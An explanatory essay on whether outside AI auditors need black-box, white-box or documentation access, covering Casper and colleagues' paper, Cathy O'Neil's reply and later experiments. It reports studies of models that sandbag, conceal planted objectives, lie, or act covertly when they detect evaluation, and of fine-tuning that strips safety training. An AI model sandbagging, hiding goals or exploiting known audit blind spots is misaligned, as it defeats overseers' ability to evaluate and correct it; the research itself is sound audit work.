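# "Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" and the Algorithmic Alignment Group's work on AI governance

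## What does the paper argue, and what do its critics answer?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), examines how much of an AI system outsiders need to see before they can judge it. An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of how its developer built it, against stated criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about the product. Companies also audit themselves, but the paper deals with audits by outsiders, who see only as much as the company or the law allows.

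Most modern AI systems are neural networks. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. As the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. A gradient shows how a small change in an input or a weight would affect a chosen measure of the output, such as the probability of a harmful reply. A tester can use gradients to look for changes that make such a reply more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model may be able to undo that.

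### Five kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, like anyone with a ChatGPT account. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets them fine-tune it.

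Software testers already used those three terms, and Casper and colleagues added two of their own. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface, but not copy the weights. Outside-the-box access means access to information about the system's development and deployment, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

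The kind of access an auditor has determines which tests they can run. Many of these tests are attacks, meaning inputs designed to make the system fail. The following table is a condensed version of the one in the paper.

| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from another model, search without gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
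| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of methods, data and source code, tests that complement the developer's own | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

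The grey-box column shows only one common case, since a developer can reveal more or less. The de facto white-box column matches the white-box column except in the last row, so an auditor could do everything the authors ask for without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Outside-the-box access doesn't overlap with the other kinds, so an auditor who has the weights but no documentation still cannot review the training data.

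### Authors, conclusions and caveats

The paper's 21 authors came from universities including MIT, Harvard, Toronto, Stanford, Northeastern and Cambridge, and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Canadian institute Mila, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Carson Ezell of Harvard and Stephen Casper of MIT were the central writers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, was one of five authors who gave high-level feedback and guidance.

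The three authors from Apollo Research contributed mainly to a few parts, including the one on the limits of black-box audits, which drew the sharpest reply. They had a stake in the question, because Apollo Research's summary of the paper (2024) describes evaluations that look inside models as a core part of the organisation's vision. The bluntest critic also has a stake, because she sells audits that do not look inside models.

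As of January 2024, the authors wrote, there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits. Developers ran most evaluations of unreleased or proprietary models themselves and chose what to publish. Some voluntarily let outsiders test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the evaluation organisation METR. As far as was publicly known, though, these outsiders got only black-box access and a little documentation, such as model cards, which are short published summaries. The authors feared that this practice would become the legal standard, and noted that Google had lobbied the European Union in 2021 against giving auditors direct access to source code.

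Some outside evaluators have since had more than black-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the research institute AVERI, describes an experiment with OpenAI in which evaluators edited a model's written reasoning, which standard black-box access does not permit. But when the piece appeared, developers still granted access voluntarily, and Apollo Research was arguing that white-box access for outside evaluators should become standard.

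Casper and colleagues drew two conclusions. First, readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditors' access and methods. Second, white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, so those who want more scrutiny should arrange for more access. Both conclusions are modest, because a black-box audit can satisfy the first by disclosing its access and methods, and the second only compares types of access.

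"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also makes a stronger claim: an audit cannot be rigorous unless the auditor has both white-box access and extensive outside-the-box access, and even then it may fall short. Most of the later dispute is about whether such access is necessary. The reasons it is not sufficient, which the paper covers in an appendix, have had less attention. Companies that choose and pay their auditors can shop for a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the work has a reason not to press for access. Audits can also be too narrow. Early outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 concentrated on dangerous capabilities and apparently left out discrimination, misinformation and resistance to attack. Funding is also short, because searching for faults may not be profitable and audits at the time relied largely on private money. A poor audit can also do harm by creating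 unwarranted trust in a system.

### The five limits and O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil is a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and heads the algorithmic auditing firm ORCAA. In February 2024 she responded to the five limits of black-box audits that the paper describes in *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five wrong, but on three of them she accepted the facts and disputed only that they matter.

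O'Neil's most direct objection was to the claim that black-box tests generalise poorly. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones are relevant. Casper and colleagues argue that such guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). O'Neil replied that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, from the company or through a regulator who insists on it, to see how the system treated actual people.

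This answer is strong for a hiring tool or an insurance price, because the people who went through the system are the ones the auditor cares about. It is weaker where no record exists, as with an unreleased model or an attack that nobody has tried yet.

The authors also say that black-box results can mislead because they depend on how the tester words the queries. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. O'Neil thinks auditors should not concern themselves with the system's reasoning as long as it consistently passes the discrimination tests, preferably a battery of them. She did not address the possibility that developers might adjust the answers.

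That omission matters because a company can deceive its auditor. In the opinion piece *Fade to grey*, the French researchers Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) recall the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which cars cut their emissions whenever they detected a test. They also cite a mathematical result showing that a platform can hand over a doctored sample of its records that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot tell from an honest sample, even when the auditor knows the true distribution. How far an auditor can rely on real historical data therefore depends on how the auditor got it. They conclude that whatever a platform discloses must come with means of checking it, such as legal procedures to reach the data on its servers.

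Two more of the limits concern diagnosis. First, a black-box auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot has a filter on its outputs, the auditor sees only the combined effect and cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. Second, when an auditor finds a fault, black-box results give the developer little help beyond retraining on the failed examples, which may leave the cause untouched. O'Neil answered on mathbabe that both points are true but neither is a flaw. She argued that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that engineers should find and repair the cause. An auditor who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

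Her example was how an algorithm from Optum, a US health company, treated Black patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount what appears to be the same case. In 2019 researchers examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the algorithm predicted future cost, and less money had historically been spent on Black patients with comparable illnesses. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

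The case supports O'Neil on detection, since outcomes were enough to show the harm. Fixing it also required knowing what the developers had set the algorithm to predict, which is outside-the-box information, but neither step required access to the weights.

The two sides nearly agree about explanations. Many black-box techniques vary an input and watch how the output changes, and Casper and colleagues report that these often fail to identify what caused a decision. Companies can exploit them to make a harmful decision look reasonable, and the justifications that language models give for their own answers tend not to match the process that produced them. O'Neil went further, calling explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and advised testing for harm instead of asking for them. But Casper and colleagues point out that a person harmed by an automated decision in the European Union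 may have a legal right to an explanation, and that compensation may depend on it.

Much of this disagreement is about what "audit" covers. Casper and colleagues count fixing technical problems and improving public understanding among an audit's purposes. Apollo Research adds that a model's good behaviour is more reassuring when the evaluator also understands what produces it. O'Neil wants an audit only to judge harm.

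A worked example in O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, shows what that narrower audit looks like. For a car insurer, her firm fits the equation

LR = c + β₁·Race + β₂·Value + β₃·FICO + ε

where LR is the outcome under study, c is a constant, Value is the car's market value, FICO is the customer's credit score and ε is whatever the other terms leave over. Value and credit score are factors that the insurer has successfully defended as legitimate. The coefficient β₁ then measures how far the outcome still varies with race after the equation has allowed for them. If β₁ is very small or not statistically significant, the audit is finished. Otherwise the insurer has an unexplained disparity to answer for. At no point does the auditor open the model.

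### Black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur, computer scientists at Stanford and MIT, made a more cautious case for testing from outside. They compared what an auditor can learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. The first three share a weakness, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

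Inspecting what goes into a model is still useful. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. Facebook might have had to justify that choice if auditors had examined the procedure early. But only the finished model provides evidence about the system people will encounter. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to that model, and Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least this much.

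They also credit black-box testing with practical advantages. It exposes few trade secrets, and it lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, even before a system is released. Regulators can standardise it because the same procedure works on different systems and still works when the architecture changes. An auditor can also run any number of test cases on an AI system, whereas a human hiring committee under audit has neither the time to answer so many nor much reason to be candid.

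This last advantage has weakened since Cen and Alur wrote that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice. Recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 24.2% of cases after evaluators removed its reasoning about being evaluated, up from 13.2% before.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not enough for every purpose. It cannot reveal what the developers intended, which matters because much of US law weighs intent, and it gives an injured individual little help in seeking redress. They agree with Casper and colleagues that broader access allows deeper audits. But they argue that access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work at scale cannot be tailored to every system. Le Merrer and Tredan have the same concern about white-box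 methods, though they also say the black box is "more a constraint than a choice" for an auditor facing a third party.

To decide how much further access a given audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a statistical test. Let f be the system and g(f) a measure of violation, defined so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For equal treatment of two groups,

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

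where η is the gap that the rule tolerates. If η is 5 percentage points, a tool that selects 30% of men and 22% of women has g(f) = 8 − 5 = 3, and it fails.

The auditor must also choose a starting presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, only strong evidence can overturn that presumption, and the company gains by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to produce the data that would clear it. This choice matters in O'Neil's insurance example, where the audit ends if β₁ is not statistically significant. A small sample can produce that result even when the disparity is real. Cen and Alur make the general point that a test of this kind can reject the presumption but cannot confirm it.

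Cen and Alur apply the scheme to a New York City law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The law concerns outcomes and requires rates, which an auditor can estimate by sampling. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access in this case.

### Where the disagreement lies

Another criterion that Cen and Alur give as an example is a limit on the worst case:

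g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, over all inputs x in some set S

Here ℓ measures how bad the output is for a given input, and the system complies only if its worst output stays within η. The formula resembles the one for selection rates, but an auditor can't check it the same way. A few thousand representative cases give a good estimate of a rate, however many possible inputs there are, but they don't give an upper bound on ℓ, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried.

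Suppose a model fails dangerously on one request in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and would need to send roughly three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A service that handles 100 million such requests a day would meet the failure about a hundred times daily. People who want the model to fail also search for requests that cause failures rather than sending random ones.

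So O'Neil and the paper are both mostly right, but about different audits. She is concerned with deployed systems that make the same sort of decision about many people, where the harm is a difference in rates and the records already exist. The paper's case is strongest for general-purpose models that may have rare and severe failures, especially before release. Its title doesn't make this distinction and is too broad as a claim about every rigorous audit, since the New York hiring law is a fair counterexample.

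O'Neil's reply overstates the case for black-box audits. She answered the first limit by writing that real records make these audits much more thorough, which is true only when the records cover the failure in question. White-box access also does not let auditors prove that a model has no failures. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a detailed mechanistic understanding of leading models was not yet possible, so they could offer only a better search for failures and stronger evidence about what a model can do.

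O'Neil's own practice also depends on more access than the label "black box" suggests. In the July 2026 SuperDataScience episode *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she said that "if you have the data, you can do a lot" and described an early case against a payday lender for the Attorney General of Illinois. Under questioning, the lender's staff claimed to have forgotten how the business worked. She reconstructed it from the company's data and showed that mandatory, useless insurance had pushed the effective annual interest rate above 500%, in a state with a cap of about 36%.

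An ordinary user sending queries could not have done any of this. She had the company's records of how it treated its customers because a state was suing. Under the paper's definitions, such records are closer to outside-the-box access.

The two kinds of audit also do not divide simply into one for old algorithms and one for new ones. O'Neil now also works with lawyers for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to AI chatbots, which run on general-purpose models. She asks the company for data over time and looks for harm across a whole class of users. This can establish what a chatbot has already done to people, but such data does not yet exist when a regulator is deciding whether to allow the next model.

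## What have experiments shown about the value of looking inside a model?

To test whether inside access helps auditors, researchers can hide a fault in a model and see who finds it. In 2024, Casper and colleagues based their case mostly on earlier research into attacks and interpretability. Since then, several teams, including one from their group at MIT, have compared black-box and white-box methods directly. The results favour fine-tuning much more than reading activations.

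### How the white-box methods work

Searching for failures with gradients works very well on images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so testers use approximations, such as using the gradient to find candidate word swaps. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such a search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. Black-box auditors can also use this method, but it works only if the two models share a weakness.

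Testers can also change the activations directly instead of the input. Activations are continuous numbers, so this avoids the difficulty with words and may make it easy to produce a failure that only a rare phrase would trigger. But there might be no real input that produces the altered activations. A failure found this way is therefore a warning, and the auditor still has to find out whether a user could cause it.

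Fine-tuning a model is a way to test for abilities that the developer's safety training may have hidden but not removed. If a very small amount of further training brings an ability back, the model almost certainly had it all along.

Finally, auditors can read a model's internal representations, often with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. With only black-box access, the auditor can collect sample answers and report that none looked biased. If no probe could recover the user's politics from the activations, that would be stronger evidence than any list of answers, because the model would have nothing to base the pandering on.

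A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to read, or in a part of the model that the auditor did not check. The example is also less practical than it looks. A chatbot has to keep track of what the user said to follow a conversation, so a probe will usually succeed when users state their politics. That success would show only that the chatbot could pander, not that it does.

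### Fine-tuning as a test

The MIT group reported its own experiment on large language models (LLMs) in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case biology that could be misused. They saved each version at eight stages and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

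They measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The unlearning method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability lowered this to 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor with only the five prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though nearly all of it was still there.

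Within 16 training steps, fine-tuning undid the unlearning from every method that left the model generally useful. One method resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks, but it had damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

This is enough to judge a model with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune it. For a model that people can only query, the auditor needs to know whether the results of tampering predict how well new prompt attacks will work. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

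Che and colleagues correctly conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of the risk from prompts. But assuming that unlearning had removed nothing would also have given a conservative estimate, because no prompt attack scored above 39% on the best models from the eight methods. A better test is whether tampering results improve forecasts of how well the strongest prompt attack will do. In one comparison, the results improved forecasts modestly, raising the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

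All of these models derive from one small Llama model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, including five with extra defences, at least one attack pushed harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. The finding that tampering removes safeguards therefore holds well beyond one model. TamperBench did not examine whether the success of tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks, so the evidence for that still comes from Che and colleagues' Llama models.

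Fine-tuning also helped with sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes an experiment with two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and gave the other three odd habits to confuse the investigation. The second team used prompts, transcripts and probes over 160 person-hours to look for the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. The probes detected the other sandbagger, but they also responded to habits such as double negatives.

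The second team then got permission to train the models and raised its score to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbaggers to full performance, but detection remained poor because the same training sometimes improved the honest models as well. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model can do, since the higher score shows that whether or not the model was sandbagging. With only two sandbaggers, both from the same base model, the game can't show how often the method would work. It might also work less well on models that had learned to sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

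### Searching for planted behaviours

The sandbagging study is one of several auditing games, experiments in which one group hides something in a model and others try to find it. In an earlier game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by Goyal, Cen and Ho.

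This result supports white-box access less strongly than it appears to, because the better-equipped teams had the training data as well as the weights. The game therefore cannot separate the value of the model's internals from the value of outside-the-box information. A team might find a planted objective by searching the documents used to plant it, without examining the weights. Only one team worked with queries alone, so its failure may have had as much to do with its members as with their access.

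AuditBench compares individual tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a larger Llama model, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model.

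The three best tools were all black-box. Each used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and success rose to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most, and lowered it by three to four points on the models trained most strongly against confession. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest and cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

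White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. Chatting with one model revealed its bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so AuditBench doesn't show that black-box auditing is enough.

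Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found the same ranking with models that kept a secret, such as the user's gender. White-box tools consistently helped their AI auditor, but a black-box technique, writing the start of the model's reply, helped more. Many chat products do not let users do this, so "black-box" in these comparisons covers more access than an ordinary account offers. The results therefore partly support richer query access.

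Black-box tools do so well partly because the models' outputs reveal the planted behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Black-box tools were more successful on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled this factor directly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten available facts. Some models also learned to explain the rule honestly, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor received ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradients improved accuracy by 3 to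 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal tool can add:

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The auditor has to predict the model's decision Y on a new input X. Acc is the best accuracy the auditor could reach with the listed information. D is the set of queries and answers, V is the model's explanation, and W is the output of the white-box tool. I is mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the queries and explanation already reveal the model's decision rule, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. The tool can help most when the model's explanation is useless, which is also when an auditor has most reason to worry.

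Tests on planted behaviours may even overstate how well white-box tools work, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in the activations, and faults that arise in ordinary training may not. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. After the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

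Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Some versions of the agent saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The experiment excluded methods that alter activations, so the result counts against reading a model's internals but doesn't test intervening on them. An auditor with query access could also have answered every question by making the edit and running the model.

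### When queries are enough

For small prediction models, queries can reveal almost everything. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated stroke patients and planted a relationship in some of them. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs when it had a tool for running calculations, and it did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. Without the tool, its reading of the raw weights became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

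Their follow-up, Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used data from real stroke patients. Through queries alone, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effects were real but small. The audited networks have at most 25 inputs, so an auditor can explore them far more thoroughly than a chatbot that accepts any text.

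### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho ask how much access to a model an auditor needs when more data or computing power could substitute for it. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 case for black-box access as a minimum. For each of three audit tasks, the researchers trained probes with many combinations of three resources: how much of the model the probe could use, how many queries it got, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power.

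The first level of access was the model's final answer. The next added the probabilities or raw scores behind that answer, and further levels added the activations of the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. The probes began with the layer nearest the output and worked back.

The researchers measured success on two of the tasks by AUROC. For lie detection, this is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.50, and one that perfectly separates lies from honest replies has an AUROC of 1.

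| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting falsified responses | AUROC rises from about 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | helps up to about 100 queries per model | rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | the first hidden layer adds 0.13 AUROC, later ones 0.01 or less each | adds 0.17 AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | adds at most 0.035 AUROC |

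The fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it. This supports O'Neil's approach and fits Cen and Alur's conclusion about the New York hiring law.

To falsify a response, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to another, similar input. The switch can't be detected from a yes or no answer, so probes given only predictions performed at chance however much data they had. Activations from the first hidden layer helped because that layer retains the most information about the input, which makes the mismatch easier to detect. Even so, an average of 0.69 is far from reliable. The experiment also assumes that a developer willing to falsify answers will hand over genuine activations from the substituted input. Auditors who can run the model themselves avoid the problem.

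Goyal and colleagues tested probes for lies on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90. Probes given one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts, a thirtieth as many, and 0.98 with 3,000. The benefit of inside access varied by model. Probes that used only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on one model could require too much or too little for another.

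The high scores did not carry over to new kinds of lie. The training examples came from models instructed to deceive. When the researchers tested the same probes on models that lied for other reasons, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made results on new kinds of lie worse, and sometimes more access did too. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for deception in a new model won't know in advance what kind to train for, so 0.67 is the more relevant score.

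Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, so the results for fairness and falsified responses may not hold for large language models. The scores also depend on the probes the researchers tried, and a better method might score higher with the same access. Goyal and colleagues measured the value of reading activations, but they did not test gradients, documentation or the kind of fine-tuning that recovered hidden abilities in the experiments by Che and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues.

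## How can deeper access be given safely, and what do auditors get now?

None of these experiments isolated the value of outside-the-box information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The argument for giving auditors this information is based on how they work and on cases in which company documents changed an outsider's conclusions.

### What documents and data add

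Fine-tuning gave the clearest results in the experiments, but it is hard to do well. Casper and colleagues point out that it needs precisely configured code and settings, which often take developers weeks or months of testing to find. An auditor who starts from scratch may fine-tune badly and mistake the failure for evidence that the model is safe. Access to the developer's code makes that mistake less likely.

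Other information helps auditors decide what to test. If a developer trained a chatbot on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the chatbot may have picked up that group's biases. An auditor who knows who the raters were can tell which biases to look for. Internal test results also help, because the auditor can concentrate on whatever the developer didn't test.

An auditor with access to the training data can trace a fault to its source. Researchers who searched popular public datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors may also need the data to look for examples that attackers planted, or to judge whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully.

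Internal records also let auditors check how a developer responded to its own findings. If the developer claims to have fixed a fault, the auditor can examine the training examples used for the fix and compare the model before and after. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take fewer risks if they know outsiders will read these records.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a recent example. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models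 was low. But it thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold, which it could not have learned by querying a model.

Auditors can also benefit from the help of the developer's staff. After METR's early audit of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult research, and most people who are good at it work for AI companies. But a developer who knows the method in advance can prepare the model for it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors make specific requests for help and that developers answer them in good faith. They leave open how a law could require this without giving developers influence over the result.

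### Protecting weights and trade secrets

The main objection to deeper access is that it could cause leaks. Competitors could learn trade secrets, and criminals could misuse stolen weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper also co-authored that paper.

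Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used credits worth about $600,000. In May, hackers probed METR's public servers, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to leading models. METR had accidentally put unpublished outputs from sensitive models in the wrong database, and a flaw in one server could have exposed them. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the hackers had used it. The company data METR lists in its account includes access keys, model outputs and details of training, but not weights. Safeguards that protect only weights would therefore leave much of the data an evaluator holds exposed.

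Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguard is to give auditors de facto white-box access through an interface to the developer's servers. OpenAI already offered customers a limited version, letting them fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving its weights. Under a more flexible proposal, auditors get a mock model and mock data that they can examine completely. They write and debug their tests on these, then submit the tests to run on the real model. This works better for tests planned in advance than for open-ended exploration, in which auditors use each result to decide what to ask next. Auditors also have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model.

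Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not guarantee that they stay secret. Casper and colleagues note that an interface might reveal the product of a weight and the activation that feeds into it. Anyone who also knows the activation can divide one by the other and recover the weight. The same problem can arise for a whole layer, whose central calculation is usually

y = Wx

where x is the list of activations going in, W is the table of weights and y is the list of results. Suppose x has n entries and an auditor records x and y for n inputs, none of whose activations is a combination of the others. Putting the recorded lists side by side as the columns of two tables, X and Y, gives

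W = YX⁻¹

so the auditor can calculate every weight in the layer. A language model computes a new x for each word or word fragment, so for a layer with 4,096 inputs, a few thousand words of text could be enough. Rounding errors would make this harder in practice, but not impossible.

An interface that returns unlimited raw activations can therefore reveal the weights it is meant to protect. It could instead return only finished results, such as a probe's scores, or limit how many activations an auditor may read, but either restriction rules out some legitimate work. Charnock and colleagues note that even with grey-box access, evaluators may be able to work out details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities. Casper and colleagues want developers to be able to object to particular requests and get a ruling. They say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface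 is an open research problem.

The physical safeguard is a secure room on the developer's premises, where auditors can work directly with the model but would find it harder to take anything away. The precedent is nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Those inspectors work under agreements between governments, while an AI auditor usually has only a contract with the company. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say it is unclear whether companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as firmly as their own employees.

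Casper and colleagues take their legal safeguards from financial auditing. Financial auditors train in handling confidential material and sign contracts that penalise disclosure. Written terms of engagement set out what they may see and do for each client. In the United States, the law also restricts conflicts of interest, and regulators can punish auditors who profit from a client's information. Casper and colleagues conclude that such measures could make AI auditors about as safe as a company's own employees. They add that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. They argue from precedent and had no measurements of leaks from AI audits.

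### Why developers resist

Deeper audits might make developers' products more credible and help engineers find the causes of faults. But Casper and colleagues think that, without a legal requirement, companies have stronger reasons to refuse them. An auditor might find poor performance, security holes or careless risk management, and the company could then face bad publicity or lawsuits. A good interface would address companies' concerns about leaks, but not their concerns about what an auditor might find.

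In 2021, Google lobbied against access to source code on the grounds that there would always be "better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right, because a neural network's source code shows little about what the network learned in training. But auditors look at more than performance, and source code can reveal decisions that no set of outputs would.

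Casper and colleagues expected black-box audits to persist because regulators tend to write established practice into their rules. Outsiders also struggle to improve white-box methods without access, and as long as those methods are poor, there seems to be little reason to grant it. Weak results from tools that read activations are therefore not a decisive argument against letting outsiders use them.

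### Access levels and actual practice

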